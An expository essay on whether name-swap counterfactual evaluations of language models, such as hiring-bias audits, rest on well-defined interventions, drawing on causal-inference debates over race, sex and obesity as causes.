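# Whether counterfactual evaluations of AI models rest on well-defined interventions

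## What a counterfactual evaluation of a model tests

In a counterfactual evaluation of an AI model, evaluators change one feature of the model's input, keep the rest the same, and attribute any change in the output to that feature. Auditors use the method to look for discrimination by race or sex. Other researchers use it to find out whether a hint inserted in a question changed the answer. The method comes from field experiments on human decision-makers, and both are subject to a dispute, going back at least to the 1980s, over whether characteristics such as race can be causes at all.

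The best known of those experiments ran in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with close to 5,000 invented résumés. They chose first names from Massachusetts birth certificates that were far more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not hear them as African-American names. For most advertisements they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly gave one of each pair an African-American-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with African-American-sounding names,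 with 2,435 résumés in each group.

Because the names were assigned at random, they caused the gap. Most readers conclude instead that race caused it, which requires a further premise about what names convey. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge in a footnote that the effects are technically about "the racial soundingness of names", and they list among the experiment's weaknesses that they were "not assigning race but only race-specific names". Yet they also conclude that employers "use race as a factor when reviewing resumes".

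The researchers tried hardest to rule out the explanation that employers were responding to social class, perhaps taking a name like Latoya as a sign of a poor background. If so, then within each group of the same race and sex, names more common among children of educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks. The correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four groups. This is weak evidence against the class explanation, since each correlation rests on eight or nine names and none was statistically significant.

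### A model in the employer's place

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same design on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* Their prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a real job posting and a candidate profile, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether the candidate should get a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that matched in education, job history, age and gender and differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, said yes to only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and to only the Black-sounding name in 443, so its yes rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for White-sounding names. Of the 13 models released since 2024, none significantly favored White-sounding names and nine favored Black-sounding ones, by up to 3.01 points.

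Gao and colleagues include the step from name to race in the definition of their measure, writing that a positive gap "indicates pro-White discrimination". *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same step for sex, using names "as a gender proxy". The vocabulary that statisticians developed for experiments helps clarify the assumptions behind this step.

### Units, treatments and potential outcomes

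Take one prompt of this kind: a fixed instruction, a posting for an administrative assistant in Chicago, a profile, and a name field that holds either Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. The *unit* is the thing that receives a treatment, in this case one run of the model on the prompt. The *treatment* is whatever goes into the name field. To each treatment belongs a *potential outcome*, the answer the run would give under that name, whether or not anyone ever enters it. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the effect of the name on this unit is

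Y(Emily) − Y(Lakisha)

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stresses that an effect is always relative to an alternative. The name Lakisha Washington has no effect by itself. It has one relative to Emily Walsh, and possibly a different one relative to an empty field. The *average effect* is the mean of this difference over a population of units, here all the postings and profiles of interest, and it splits into two parts:

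E[Y(Emily) − Y(Lakisha)] = E[Y(Emily)] − E[Y(Lakisha)]

The right-hand side makes experiments possible because different units can supply the two averages. An average can also hide individual changes. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers within 5.8 percent of the pairs, but its net gap was 2.12 points because some changes offset others.

The outcome must be defined as exactly as the treatment. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a preregistered test by Vohra and Ravikiran in which applications in hiring, lending and medical triage differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction. Asking the models to rank applications instead of rating them produced effects about as large as the demographic ones.

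A second notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, describes the act of setting the name. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, give a compact definition. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable's value as a function of other variables and perhaps some noise. The expression do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves every other equation alone. For résumés arriving from real applicants, a crude model would be:

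- name = g(family background, noise)
- rest of résumé = h(family background, noise)
- prompt = template(name, rest of résumé)
- answer = f(prompt, random draws)

An evaluator who collects real résumés and compares the model's answers for Emilys and Lakishas learns how those answers correlate with names. But the résumés will also differ in schools and addresses, because family background influences these as well as names. An evaluator who performs do(name = Lakisha Washington) deletes the first equation, writes the name in, and leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged. This is an *intervention*, a change that sets one variable from outside and affects other things only through that variable. The National Academies' *Causal Inference and the Assessment of Racial Discrimination* likewise distinguishes the probability of an outcome when researchers have observed X = x from its probability when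 they have assigned it, and only the second supports a claim about an effect.

### Prompt and random draws

The last equation, answer = f(prompt, random draws), describes a language model quite precisely. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A sampler draws one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) writes each draw as a function of those probabilities and a noise value, which makes the entire output a function of prompt and noise. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the noise has no effect. The model then reduces to a function Y = f(X) from prompt to text, as Beckers (2025) observes in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*.

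At higher temperatures, the evaluator has to decide whether the random draws are part of the unit. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* reuses the original run's noise values with the altered prompt. Beckers argues for running the model again on the altered prompt with fresh draws and treating each result as one output that might have occurred.

Suppose a model's probability of answering yes is 60 percent for Emily and 50 percent for Lakisha. The average effect is 10 percentage points whether the two runs use separate random draws or share one. With separate draws, the answers differ in half of all pairs (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). If both runs compare the same random number with the probability of yes, the answers differ in only a tenth of pairs. The choice therefore matters when an evaluator reports how often answers change, but not when they report average gaps.

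### Why missing outcomes are the smaller obstacle

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, a standard difficulty that Holland named the "fundamental problem of causal inference." A fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic program cannot also spend that year on the old one. An employer who reads a résumé and then gets the same one under another name will probably notice. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore relied on what Holland calls the statistical solution, random assignment over many units, which gives an average effect but leaves each individual effect unknown.

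Holland's "scientific solution" uses two assumptions to infer a treatment's effect on a single unit. *Temporal stability* means that the response to a treatment does not depend on when the treatment is given. *Causal transience* means that an earlier trial does not affect the result of a later one. People rely on both when they flick a light switch up and down and conclude that it controls the lamp. They would be less sure if the lamp had already been flickering on its own. Holland regards such assumptions as strictly untestable, though careful work can make them plausible.

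A model with frozen weights is much more like the light switch than the fourth-grader, because answering a prompt doesn't change the weights and a new request contains nothing from earlier ones unless someone puts it there. The evaluator can therefore run the Emily prompt, then the Lakisha prompt, and treat the two answers as the two potential outcomes. Causal transience fails if a chat product stores memories between conversations, or if both résumés are pasted into one conversation. If the provider updates the model between the two runs, that breaks temporal stability.

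Some statisticians would object to calling the two runs one unit. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences* (2015), hold that the same object at another time is a different unit, and they call the contrary view "a fundamental mistake". The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees in the comments under his blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), arguing that carrying a result from one time to another takes assumptions, but so does carrying it from one person to another. The dispute matters little for a frozen model, because both sides accept that an assumption links the runs, and Imbens and Rubin allow that time often makes little difference for inanimate objects. An evaluator can also probe the assumption by sending the same prompt many times.

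A model can produce different outputs from the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes 1,000 runs of a prompt asking about Richard Feynman on a large open model at that setting. The runs produced 80 distinct texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because server load varied. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and rounding makes the sums differ slightly with the order. These small differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model selects. When the engineers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical.

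The temperature-0 decisions that Gao and colleagues describe as deterministic are only approximately so on hosted services. A one-word answer has less room to vary than a thousand-token biography, but a candidate near the model's threshold could still get a yes on one run and a no on the next. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the expected score. *GYROval* (2026) reports a true/false example, due to Miller, in which moving from temperature 1 to 0 shifted it from 2/3 to 3/4. Beckers treats different settings as effectively different models, and an evaluator whose client runs the product at temperature 1 should probably test it at that temperature.

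Repetition and some engineering deal with most of this. They do nothing to settle what the evaluator changed.

### When a change is well defined

Imbens and Rubin compare two everyday statements. "My headache went away because I took an aspirin" has a clear alternative, which is not taking the aspirin. "She has long hair because she is a girl" lacks a clear alternative because nobody has described an action that would have made her a boy, and the answer would depend on which action and at what age. They regard the difference as one of degree and recommend specifying the intervention. One intervention is to change the ethnicity that a résumé suggests, as in the Boston and Chicago study they cite. Another is to change the chromosomes that determine skin color at conception. People describe the result of either intervention as the effect of race, but there is no reason to expect the two effects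 to be equal.

An intervention is well defined when its description is close enough that the contrast has one answer. Three conditions get it there:

1. *The same unit can take both values.* Holland requires each unit to be "potentially exposable" to every treatment, and on that ground denies that race or gender can be a cause.
2. *The value settles the outcome, however someone set it.* Imbens and Rubin, in *Causality* (2010), a draft of their book's first chapter, illustrate the failure with aspirin tablets of different strengths: "took an aspirin" then has more than one outcome. Concrete ways of giving a variable the same value are *versions* of the treatment.
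3. *The change touches nothing else directly.* Other things may change, but only as consequences of the treatment. Mossé and colleagues discuss this under the name *modularity*, the requirement that each variable in a causal model can be set without directly setting the others.

Swapping the string "Emily Walsh" for "Lakisha Washington" in the name field meets all three conditions, but broader descriptions of the swap are less well defined. If the swap is described as a change from a White-sounding to a Black-sounding name, the treatment has as many versions as there are names. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data from Boston and Chicago, callback rates for African-American women's names ranged from 2.2 percent for Aisha to 9.6 percent for Ebony, which was higher than Emily's 7.9 percent. Chance is a poor explanation for that spread. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether all the first names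 within each of four groups had the same effect, and could reject that hypothesis only for African-American women's names. If the swap is described as a change of race, it is no longer obvious which unit takes the two values, since a run of a model has no race and the applicant does not exist.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on changing only the attribute being tested. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. The male version got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and assigned role, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. But besides the name, honorific and pronouns, the two versions also differed in phrases such as "technical lead" in the male one and "people manager" in the female one.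 In a follow-up on 300 résumés with identical phrases in both versions, the male name, honorific and pronouns raised the estimate in only four of eight cases. Where the researchers could detect that effect, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

### Five things an evaluator may be asking about

Much of the confusion over such results comes from not specifying what the intervention is meant to act on. The résumé prompt has at least five possible targets.

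| Target | What would have to change | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The text | The characters in the name field | Does this model answer this prompt differently under the other name? |
| The attribute the text conveys | Whatever lets a reader infer the applicant's race | Does the answer depend on the race the prompt suggests? |
| The person described | The applicant's race, with all that would have followed from it | Would this applicant have got the callback had she been White? |
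| The model's internal state | The model's internal encoding of race, with the prompt left alone | Does the computation behind the answer use that encoding? |
| The model's training | The data or feedback that shaped the weights | Would a model with other training treat the names alike? |

Editing the text changes the first target directly, but changes the others only if further assumptions hold. Keita and colleagues checked one of these assumptions by asking four models which group each of 504 résumé versions belonged to. The models named the intended group in at least 98.5 percent of cases for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but in only 8 percent for White ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparing the Black and White versions therefore means comparing résumés whose intended race the models recognized with résumés to which they mostly assigned no race.

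The evaluation does not test how the model would treat the same person if she had been of another race. If a real applicant had grown up White, her schools, address and first jobs might have been different, but Gao and colleagues hold those details fixed. A changed answer also doesn't establish what the model encodes internally, which could be race, social class, or only the frequency of certain letters in the training data.

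Gao and colleagues varied the names in their experiment but only observed differences in training. They suggest that newer rounds of post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behavior after it has learned from text, moved models from favoring White-sounding names to favoring Black-sounding ones. They may be right, but the 14 models they compared also differ in size and maker, and only one dates from 2023.

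## Whether an attribute that cannot be assigned can be a cause

Holland's refusal to count race or gender as a cause follows from his definition of an effect as a difference between two potential outcomes of the same unit. The argument runs as follows:

1. Only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment are causes. Cost, ethics and missing technology don't disqualify anything.
2. A treatment must be something to which each unit is potentially exposable, in each of its values. A student whose teacher coached her could have gone without coaching.
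3. An attribute is a property that a unit has. Its value can change only if the unit changes and stops being the same unit.
4. A woman therefore has an outcome as a woman and none as a man. The difference between the two does not exist for her, or for anyone else.
5. Attributes therefore have no effects, and sentences that present them as causes report associations.

Holland and Donald Rubin condensed the idea into a motto, "no causation without manipulation".

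Holland considers three explanations of one exam result: she did well because she is a woman, because she studied, or because her teacher coached her. Coaching easily qualifies as a cause. The explanation compares her score with the one she would have got without coaching, which somebody could have withheld. Studying is harder to classify. An experimenter could stop her from studying, but that would be imposed on her, like the coaching, rather than her own choice. Counting the hours she studied only measures an attribute. Holland leaves this case unresolved. On his account, the sentence about being a woman means only that women in some sense did better on the exam than men.

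That reading is hard to accept for claims about unfair treatment. Someone who says that a firm passed her over because she is a woman means more than that the firm passes over women more often. The philosopher James Woodward attributes a better reading to Holland in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims*. On this reading, her claim means that the gap between men and women would shrink or vanish if changes in law and custom eliminated biased practices. Woodward accepts this as one legitimate meaning among several. Another is that literally changing the applicant's sex, while leaving her qualifications the same, would change her prospects. He expects experiments corresponding to these different meanings to give different results.

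The line between attributes and treatments is also less sharp than the argument requires. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking might merely indicate genetic differences that also affected lung cancer. McCurdy replied that cancer rates rise with the amount people smoke and are lower among those who quit. Holland interprets this reply as a case for treating smoking as a cause, since people can smoke more or less and can quit. So a variable's name doesn't settle whether it is an attribute. Holland also doesn't explain which changes leave a unit the same. He has no doubt that a student remains the same student after coaching, though coaching changes her too.

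### The role Holland leaves for race

Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, keeps the conclusion but argues that race has a significant role in causal studies. It matters through its *interaction* with causal variables, which means that a treatment can have a different effect in one racial group than in another. For a treatment t, an alternative c and an attribute A with values a and b, the interaction is

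E[Y_t − Y_c | A = a] − E[Y_t − Y_c | A = b]

The interaction is the difference between two average effects, each within one group, so nobody has to change groups. If coaching raises women's scores by 8 points and men's by 3, the interaction is 5 points. Holland's own example is a study of tests designed to manipulate the distribution of Black and White test takers' scores.

Plenty of research on groups already has this form. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, 2017) mention the experts behind the UK's alcohol guidelines, who reviewed the effects of drinking on men and women separately and recommended the same limits for both. Kellermann (*Causation and Manipulation IV*) suggests randomizing whether people apply for a job, estimating the effect of applying for men and for women, and comparing the two. He concedes that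 the difference is not a causal effect in Holland's sense, but he sees that as a problem only for people who rank causal conclusions above all other useful ones.

### Whether race could have been different

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, rejects two parts of the argument. One is the assumption that every cause has a well-defined effect in the potential-outcomes model. Holland finds it difficult to conceive of a child's achievement in primary school as a treatment, and so denies that it can be a cause of the child's choice of secondary school. Yet achievement plainly influences which schools will admit the child. Marcellesi concludes that some real causes lie outside the model. A defender could answer that Holland misclassified achievement, since tutoring could in principle raise it. Even if Marcellesi is right, his conclusion doesn't help anyone who wants to measure an effect,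 because an undefined effect can't have a size, such as two percentage points.

Marcellesi also rejects the claim that a person's race could not have been different. Holland supports this claim by saying that race could not be a treatment in an experiment. But a potential outcome requires only a possible state of affairs in which the unit has the other value, and Marcellesi sees no reason why an experiment must be able to bring that state about. He seems clearly right, since a world in which nobody ever ran an experiment is possible, yet no experiment could have produced it. He replaces the motto with "No causation without counterfactual states".

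He then describes an experiment that would assign race. Suppose that race is a function of biological and environmental factors, r = f(b, e). Thirty days after conception, researchers randomly assign both, the biological factors by genetic engineering and the environmental ones by swapping embryos between mothers. The experiment is morally objectionable and nobody can carry it out, but it breaks no law of nature, and Holland requires only that a cause be assignable in principle. Marcellesi notes that the experiment fails for anyone who thinks a person's race depends on who her biological parents are. For everyone else, it partly answers the worry about identity, because the embryo exists before the treatment and presumably survives it.

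It is less clear that anyone wants to know the result. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, considers a candidate whom an employer turned down last week. Whether the employer discriminated is a different question from whether she would have got the job after living her whole life as a person of another race. After such a life she would probably never have applied. Daniel and colleagues have a similar complaint about the claim that some Caucasians would have had a lower risk of disease "had they been Afro-Caribbean". It is unclear whether they would have been Afro-Caribbean from conception, and whether they would have grown up in their own families or in Afro-Caribbean families that were similar in some unspecified respect. Marcellesi gives good reason to think that some alternative is possible, but a comparison requires specifying which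 one.

In his positive argument, Marcellesi imagines a society with two racial groups, A and B, and a single employer. The workers have the same education, experience, skills and diligence, but the employer believes that the work of As is worth 30 percent less than that of Bs and pays As accordingly. The natural explanation of an A's low wage is that she is an A and the employer has this belief. Marcellesi thinks that people who deny that race is a cause must give up this explanation. They usually cite the employer's perception of her race instead, but he objects that something has to cause the perception.

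Holland could reply that the employer's belief affects the two groups differently. Suppose a B earns 100 and an A earns 70. If the employer dropped the belief, the A's wage would rise by 30 and the B's would stay the same. This difference of 30 is an interaction of the kind Holland allows, and it equals the effect that Marcellesi attributes to race. But the reply doesn't explain why the belief lowers this worker's wage and not her colleague's, and it is hard to explain that without saying that she is an A. Marcellesi therefore has the stronger argument. Still, his example is clear because he stipulated that the workers differ only in their group, so "had she been a B" can mean only one thing. We can't assume this about workers in real labor markets.

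### Causes without an experimenter

The philosopher Clark Glymour objected to Holland's argument in a comment that the journal printed with it. Kellermann quotes his central point that if people talk in a way that an analysis rules out, and understand each other well enough, "there is something going on that the analysis has not caught." Glymour returned to the subject in 2014 with the epidemiologist Maria Glymour. Tolbert's *Causal Agnosticism About Race* (2024) sorts the literature into four camps and places both among those who hold that race is a cause in some way that doesn't involve manipulation.

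The appeal to ordinary speech has force against Holland's fifth step, but Holland himself calls all three sentences, including the one about the woman and the exam, perfectly understandable. The problem arises when someone puts a number on the effect. Daniel and colleagues, who regard the controversy as "something of a storm in a teacup", distinguish the statement that an exposure is a cause of a disease from the statement that the exposure, at one level compared with another, raises the risk of the disease by 20 percent. They think it would be very strange to bar race and sex from statements of the first kind. A statement of the second kind is meaningful only if readers roughly agree on what the comparison is. Evaluations of language models mostly report gaps in percentage points, which are statements of the second kind, so the Glymours' defense of the first kind does not cover them.

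*Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) defines a cause without reference to an experimenter, as a variable that other variables respond to. Sex is a cause under this definition because hormone levels and height respond to it. Pearl regards manipulation as only a convenient way to investigate such dependencies. In his smoking example, no law or school program can make everyone stop smoking, but a law can ban cigarette advertising. Researchers who vary the advertising may still want to know the effect of smoking itself, because that effect is a stable biological fact that carries over to other places and policies. For variables that nobody can set directly, such as obesity, Pearl imagines "Lady Nature" changing them by delicate surgery and leaving everything that responds to them free to respond.

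Holland and Pearl disagree about what an arrow in a causal diagram can stand for. Holland calls an arrow from an attribute A to a response Y meaningless. For Pearl, it stands for an equation such as

height = f(sex, nutrition, other causes)

which yields a height for either sex while the other inputs stay the same. The equation thus contains the very counterfactual that Holland says does not exist. Writing it down doesn't refute him, because the modeler still needs a reason to believe that the function has a value at the other input for this unit. Biology supplies reasons in the case of sex and height. Race is more doubtful. If it is socially constructed, a possibility that Mossé and colleagues take seriously, then some of the variables that seem to respond to race may be part of what race is, and it isn't obvious that even Lady Nature could operate on one without the other.

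### Identity and independent variation

Weinberger argues that whether race can be a cause depends on whether it can vary independently of a person's other properties, not on whether she would still be the same individual if her race changed. He starts from the purpose of asking whether a relationship is causal, which is to distinguish a cause from a mere sign. When patients who took a drug recover, either the drug helped them or taking it was merely a sign of the sort of person who would have recovered anyway. A randomized trial can distinguish these possibilities because it varies the drug while the patients' other properties have the same distribution in both groups. But if a group's members could not have been outside it without differing in every other respect as well, there would be no difference between membership causing an outcome and membership being a sign of it.

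Whether a thing keeps its identity when an attribute changes does not determine whether that attribute can vary independently of others. A woman remains the same person as she ages from 40 to 50, but her age cannot change unless the calendar year or her year of birth also changes, so no comparison isolates age from both. A gold ring arguably could not have been the same ring had it been brass, but a jeweler can still find out what the metal contributes to the weight by casting a brass ring in the same mold.

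Genes are a more serious test, because a person has them from conception and has no more say over them than over race. Daniel and colleagues discuss a mutation in the gene BRCA1. Nobody can yet arrange for a person not to have inherited it, but Daniel and colleagues find the alternative clear enough. The person does not inherit the mutation, while all her other genes and the surrounding conditions at that moment stay the same. This seems to be the best evidence for Weinberger's diagnosis, because the mutation is an attribute in the everyday sense, yet its effect is well defined because it can vary alone. Woodward, quoted in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, similarly holds that a causal claim fails when there is "no basis for disentangling, even conceptually", the effects of the cause from those of other changes.

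Weinberger is agnostic about whether there are causes that nobody could manipulate even in principle, and he says it is far from clear that anyone can make sense of changing race and nothing else.

The statistical counterpart of independent variation is *positivity*, the condition that for every combination of other characteristics, each value of the treatment has some chance of occurring. Tolbert argues that race often violates it. If discrimination has kept every member of a group out of the wealthy class, no amount of data from that society can separate the effect of race from the effect of wealth. For this reason, and because it is ambiguous what a change of race would involve, he concludes that it is reasonable to withhold judgment on whether race causes any given outcome. He presents this as a claim about evidence and leaves open whether race is in fact a cause. His doubts apply mainly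 to observational studies, since an experimenter who assigns names to résumés at random can create the combinations that are missing from society.

### When the unit is a run of a model

In the résumé test on language models, the unit is a run of the model, and race is not an attribute of a run. The name is a treatment that someone applies to the run, like coaching given to a student. Holland's objection therefore does not apply to a claim about the effect of the name. This holds even if a different prompt makes a different run, because the rest of the prompt can be kept identical, which makes the comparison informative either way.

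The objection still applies to claims about the person the prompt describes. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, observes that algorithmic auditors often use counterfactuals "to estimate the causal effects of protected attributes like race". A name swap doesn't change anybody's race. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* (2021), an earlier version of his article, Weinberger makes this point about the Boston and Chicago experiment, where the name on the résumé changes and "the applicant remains black." This is literally true if an auditor copies a real applicant's file and edits the name, but if the auditor made the applicant up, there is nobody whose race could change or stay the same.

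On Pearl's view, a real applicant's race could still be a cause of the model's answer. Her parents' choice of name may have depended on the family's race, and the answer may depend on the name. Swapping the name tests only the second dependency. Evidence for the first has to come from actual applicants, where Tolbert's problems with positivity arise again.

Holland's distinction also applies to attributes of the model. In the experiment by Gao, Jiang and Yan, the effect of the name differed by 5.13 percentage points between GPT-3.5-turbo and the newer model at the other extreme. This is an interaction of the kind Holland recommends studying, with the name as the treatment and the model's release date as the attribute. Saying that GPT-3.5-turbo favored White-sounding names because it dates from 2023 is like saying that the student did well because she is a woman. Both statements report an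 association, the first across 14 models. By contrast, particular feedback in training could be a cause of the preference, because developers could train two copies of the same starting model, one with that feedback and one without it.

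## When the same change can be made in several ways

Holland's point about identity is a weak objection to treating obesity as a cause, because a person who loses weight remains the same person. Epidemiologists still disagree about whether "the effect of obesity on mortality" has a definite meaning, because people can lose the same amount of weight in different ways. Evaluators of language models face the same problem. A prompt can use a name, a pronoun or an explicit statement to indicate that an applicant is a woman, and the model's answer may depend on which one it uses.

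Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman raised the problem in a 2008 article, *Does obesity shorten life?* Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, retells their argument with two trials that reduce obesity, one through exercise and the other through diet. Hernán and Taubman expect lower mortality in the exercise trial, because exercise and diet also affect health in ways unrelated to weight. There is no more reason to call one result the effect of obesity than the other. Hernán and Taubman suggest that anyone who wants to inform policy should study behaviors such as exercise rather than obesity itself.

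Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, make the same point about a man they call Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between his 35th birthday and the age of 40. In one universe, he gains the weight by exercising less and dies of a heart attack at 49. In another universe, identical until his 35th birthday, he gains it by eating more and has no fatal heart attack before 50. Whether gaining 20 kilograms would kill Zeus by 50 therefore depends on how he gains it. An intervention such as taking a particular weight-loss pill doesn't have this problem, because it specifies what Zeus would do.

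Zeus's case violates *consistency*, the condition that a unit's observed outcome equals its potential outcome under the treatment it received, or Y = Y(x) for every unit with X = x. For example, if a woman took an aspirin and her headache went away, then her outcome under aspirin is that the headache went away. Consistency presupposes that Y(x) is a single outcome, which it isn't when the treatment is Zeus's weight gain.

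An intervention can't be described with complete precision, and it doesn't need to be. A trial of running need not specify whether participants circle the park clockwise, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference. But Hernán and Robins say we don't know whether a description leaves out something important. In their example, the protocol for a surgical trial omits how to match patients with surgeons. Two research teams could follow it with identical populations and get different death rates. In one trial, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, the matching ignores risk and experience, so many high-risk patients get inexperienced surgeons. Randomizing patients between surgery and no surgery doesn't remove this difference, because it arises within the surgery group.

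### A cause made of two others

Total cholesterol is a harder case than weight because the problem is in the variable itself. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) describes a hypothetical population in which total cholesterol is a function of HDL, which tends to prevent heart disease, and LDL, which tends to cause it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
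|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Twenty percent of the population have high HDL and 40 percent independently have high LDL, which gives an overall heart disease rate of about 48 percent. Bringing everyone to medium total cholesterol could reduce that rate to 10 percent or raise it to 80 percent, depending on how it is done.

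A randomized trial would not reveal the ambiguity. If the drug in the trial raised HDL and lowered LDL, the researchers would find a rate of 10 percent, and they could not tell from their data that another drug could produce the same total cholesterol and a rate of 80 percent. Spirtes and Scheines call such a single figure misleading. They consider three answers that would be more honest: giving the whole range, putting probabilities on the underlying combinations, or admitting that one can't tell.

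They then change the numbers so that both ways of having medium total cholesterol carry a 0.3 risk of heart disease. A doctor can still reach the medium level in two ways, but the choice no longer changes the risk of heart disease. It still changes the risk of another disease in their example, which is 0.9 for people with high HDL and 0.2 for people with low HDL. A variable can therefore have a determinate effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another.

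Dong uses the contrast with cholesterol to criticize Hernán and Taubman. In the original example, even a perfectly clean change in total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease, because the change has to be in HDL, LDL or both. The exercise trial may have a different flaw, because exercise affects mortality partly by a route that bypasses obesity. Philosophers call such an intervention "ham-handed" or "fat-handed". Such side effects cause bias, which researchers can sometimes remove, for instance by separately estimating what exercise does apart from its influence on weight and subtracting that. Either flaw could make two trials disagree. Telling which flaw applies to obesity requires knowing how fat tissue causes disease, which Hernán and Taubman don't discuss. The objection seems fair, because they show that weight-loss trials can disagree, but not that obesity lacks an effect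 of its own.

### Pearl's reply

Pearl gives a more sweeping answer. He takes do(obesity = x) to mean a minimal change in obesity alone, the kind he imagines Lady Nature making, rather than a change in diet or exercise. He calls it "manipulation-neutral". Someone who wants the effect of a diet can write do(diet = z), which is a legitimate but different quantity. In a 2015 blog post, Pearl compared denying that obesity has effects of its own because weight-loss methods have side effects to denying that stars move because telescopes are imperfect.

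He also maintains that consistency is a theorem, not an assumption. In a structural causal model, Y(x) is the value Y takes under do(X = x). If X already equals x for a unit, replacing the equation for X with X = x doesn't change the inputs to the other equations, so Y keeps its value. Therefore Y(x) = Y whenever X = x, and no discovery about diets could make this false.

Pearl's best example is the gas pressure in a tire, which nobody can change without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of air, each of which has its own side effects. Yet people talk sensibly about how tire pressure affects a bumpy ride without mentioning how the pressure got there. He adds that, by Hernán and Taubman's criterion, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, which would make it hard to explain why doctors measure it.

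A manipulation-neutral effect can also guide decisions. In the comments under his 2015 post, Pearl supposes that one unit of obesity, by itself, shortens life by 20 years. Searching for a way to reduce obesity would then be worthwhile, even if the method had side effects. If the figure were 0.1 years, even a perfect drug would add only about a month of life per unit, and the search would be a waste of money.

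The theorem is correct, but it assumes a model in which Y depends on X and can't show that a given variable belongs in such a model. In the original cholesterol example, no equation relating heart disease to total cholesterol alone would predict the results of every drug, so the model needs HDL and LDL as separate variables instead. Pearl similarly grants that body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which a vector of many factors would ideally describe. His defense is much more convincing for that vector than for weight alone.

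### What the two sides concede

Hernán's fullest statement of his view is *Does water kill?* (2016). The title's question has no clear answer until someone adds details, such as that the water comes from the Broad Street pump, the source of a famous cholera outbreak in London. On his web page, Hernán still gives "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" as an example of a question that people take for granted but that isn't a good scientific question.

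He and Robins argue against leaving the intervention unspecified. A study that compares the death rates of obese and nonobese people at age 40 implicitly corresponds to a trial that instantly gives obese people a body mass index of 25 ("through a massive liposuction?"). Hardly anyone undergoes such a change, so the data contain no outcomes for it. Researchers who don't specify the intervention also can't be sure which other differences between people to adjust for, because these may depend on the intervention.

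These are good reasons to distrust an estimate, but weaker reasons to think the question has no meaning. Hernán and Robins don't require an intervention to be feasible. They accept that scientists could discuss the effects of genetic variants before anyone could modify genes.

It is less clear what makes an intervention well defined, a question that three critics of this approach to causation, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), raised in *Authors' Reply to*, their response to a letter by VanderWeele and others. VanderWeele (2018) offers a definition in the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*. An intervention that sets X to x is well defined for an outcome Y and a population if, for each individual, only one value of Y is possible once X equals x, given natural laws and everything else about the world. A single probability distribution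 for Y is also enough, which matters for language models because their answers are partly random.

By this definition, a change in one genetic variant, such as the BRCA1 mutation, is usually well defined, since it can vary alone. Changing a town's temperature from 40 to 30 degrees is poorly defined, because the wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighboring towns might also have to differ, and they could differ in many ways. Human actions tend to be clearer, but "taking the pill" is ambiguous if it matters whether the patient takes it in the morning or the evening. Using a less detailed outcome can help, since two versions of an action that lead to slightly different blood pressures may both leave a patient below 130.

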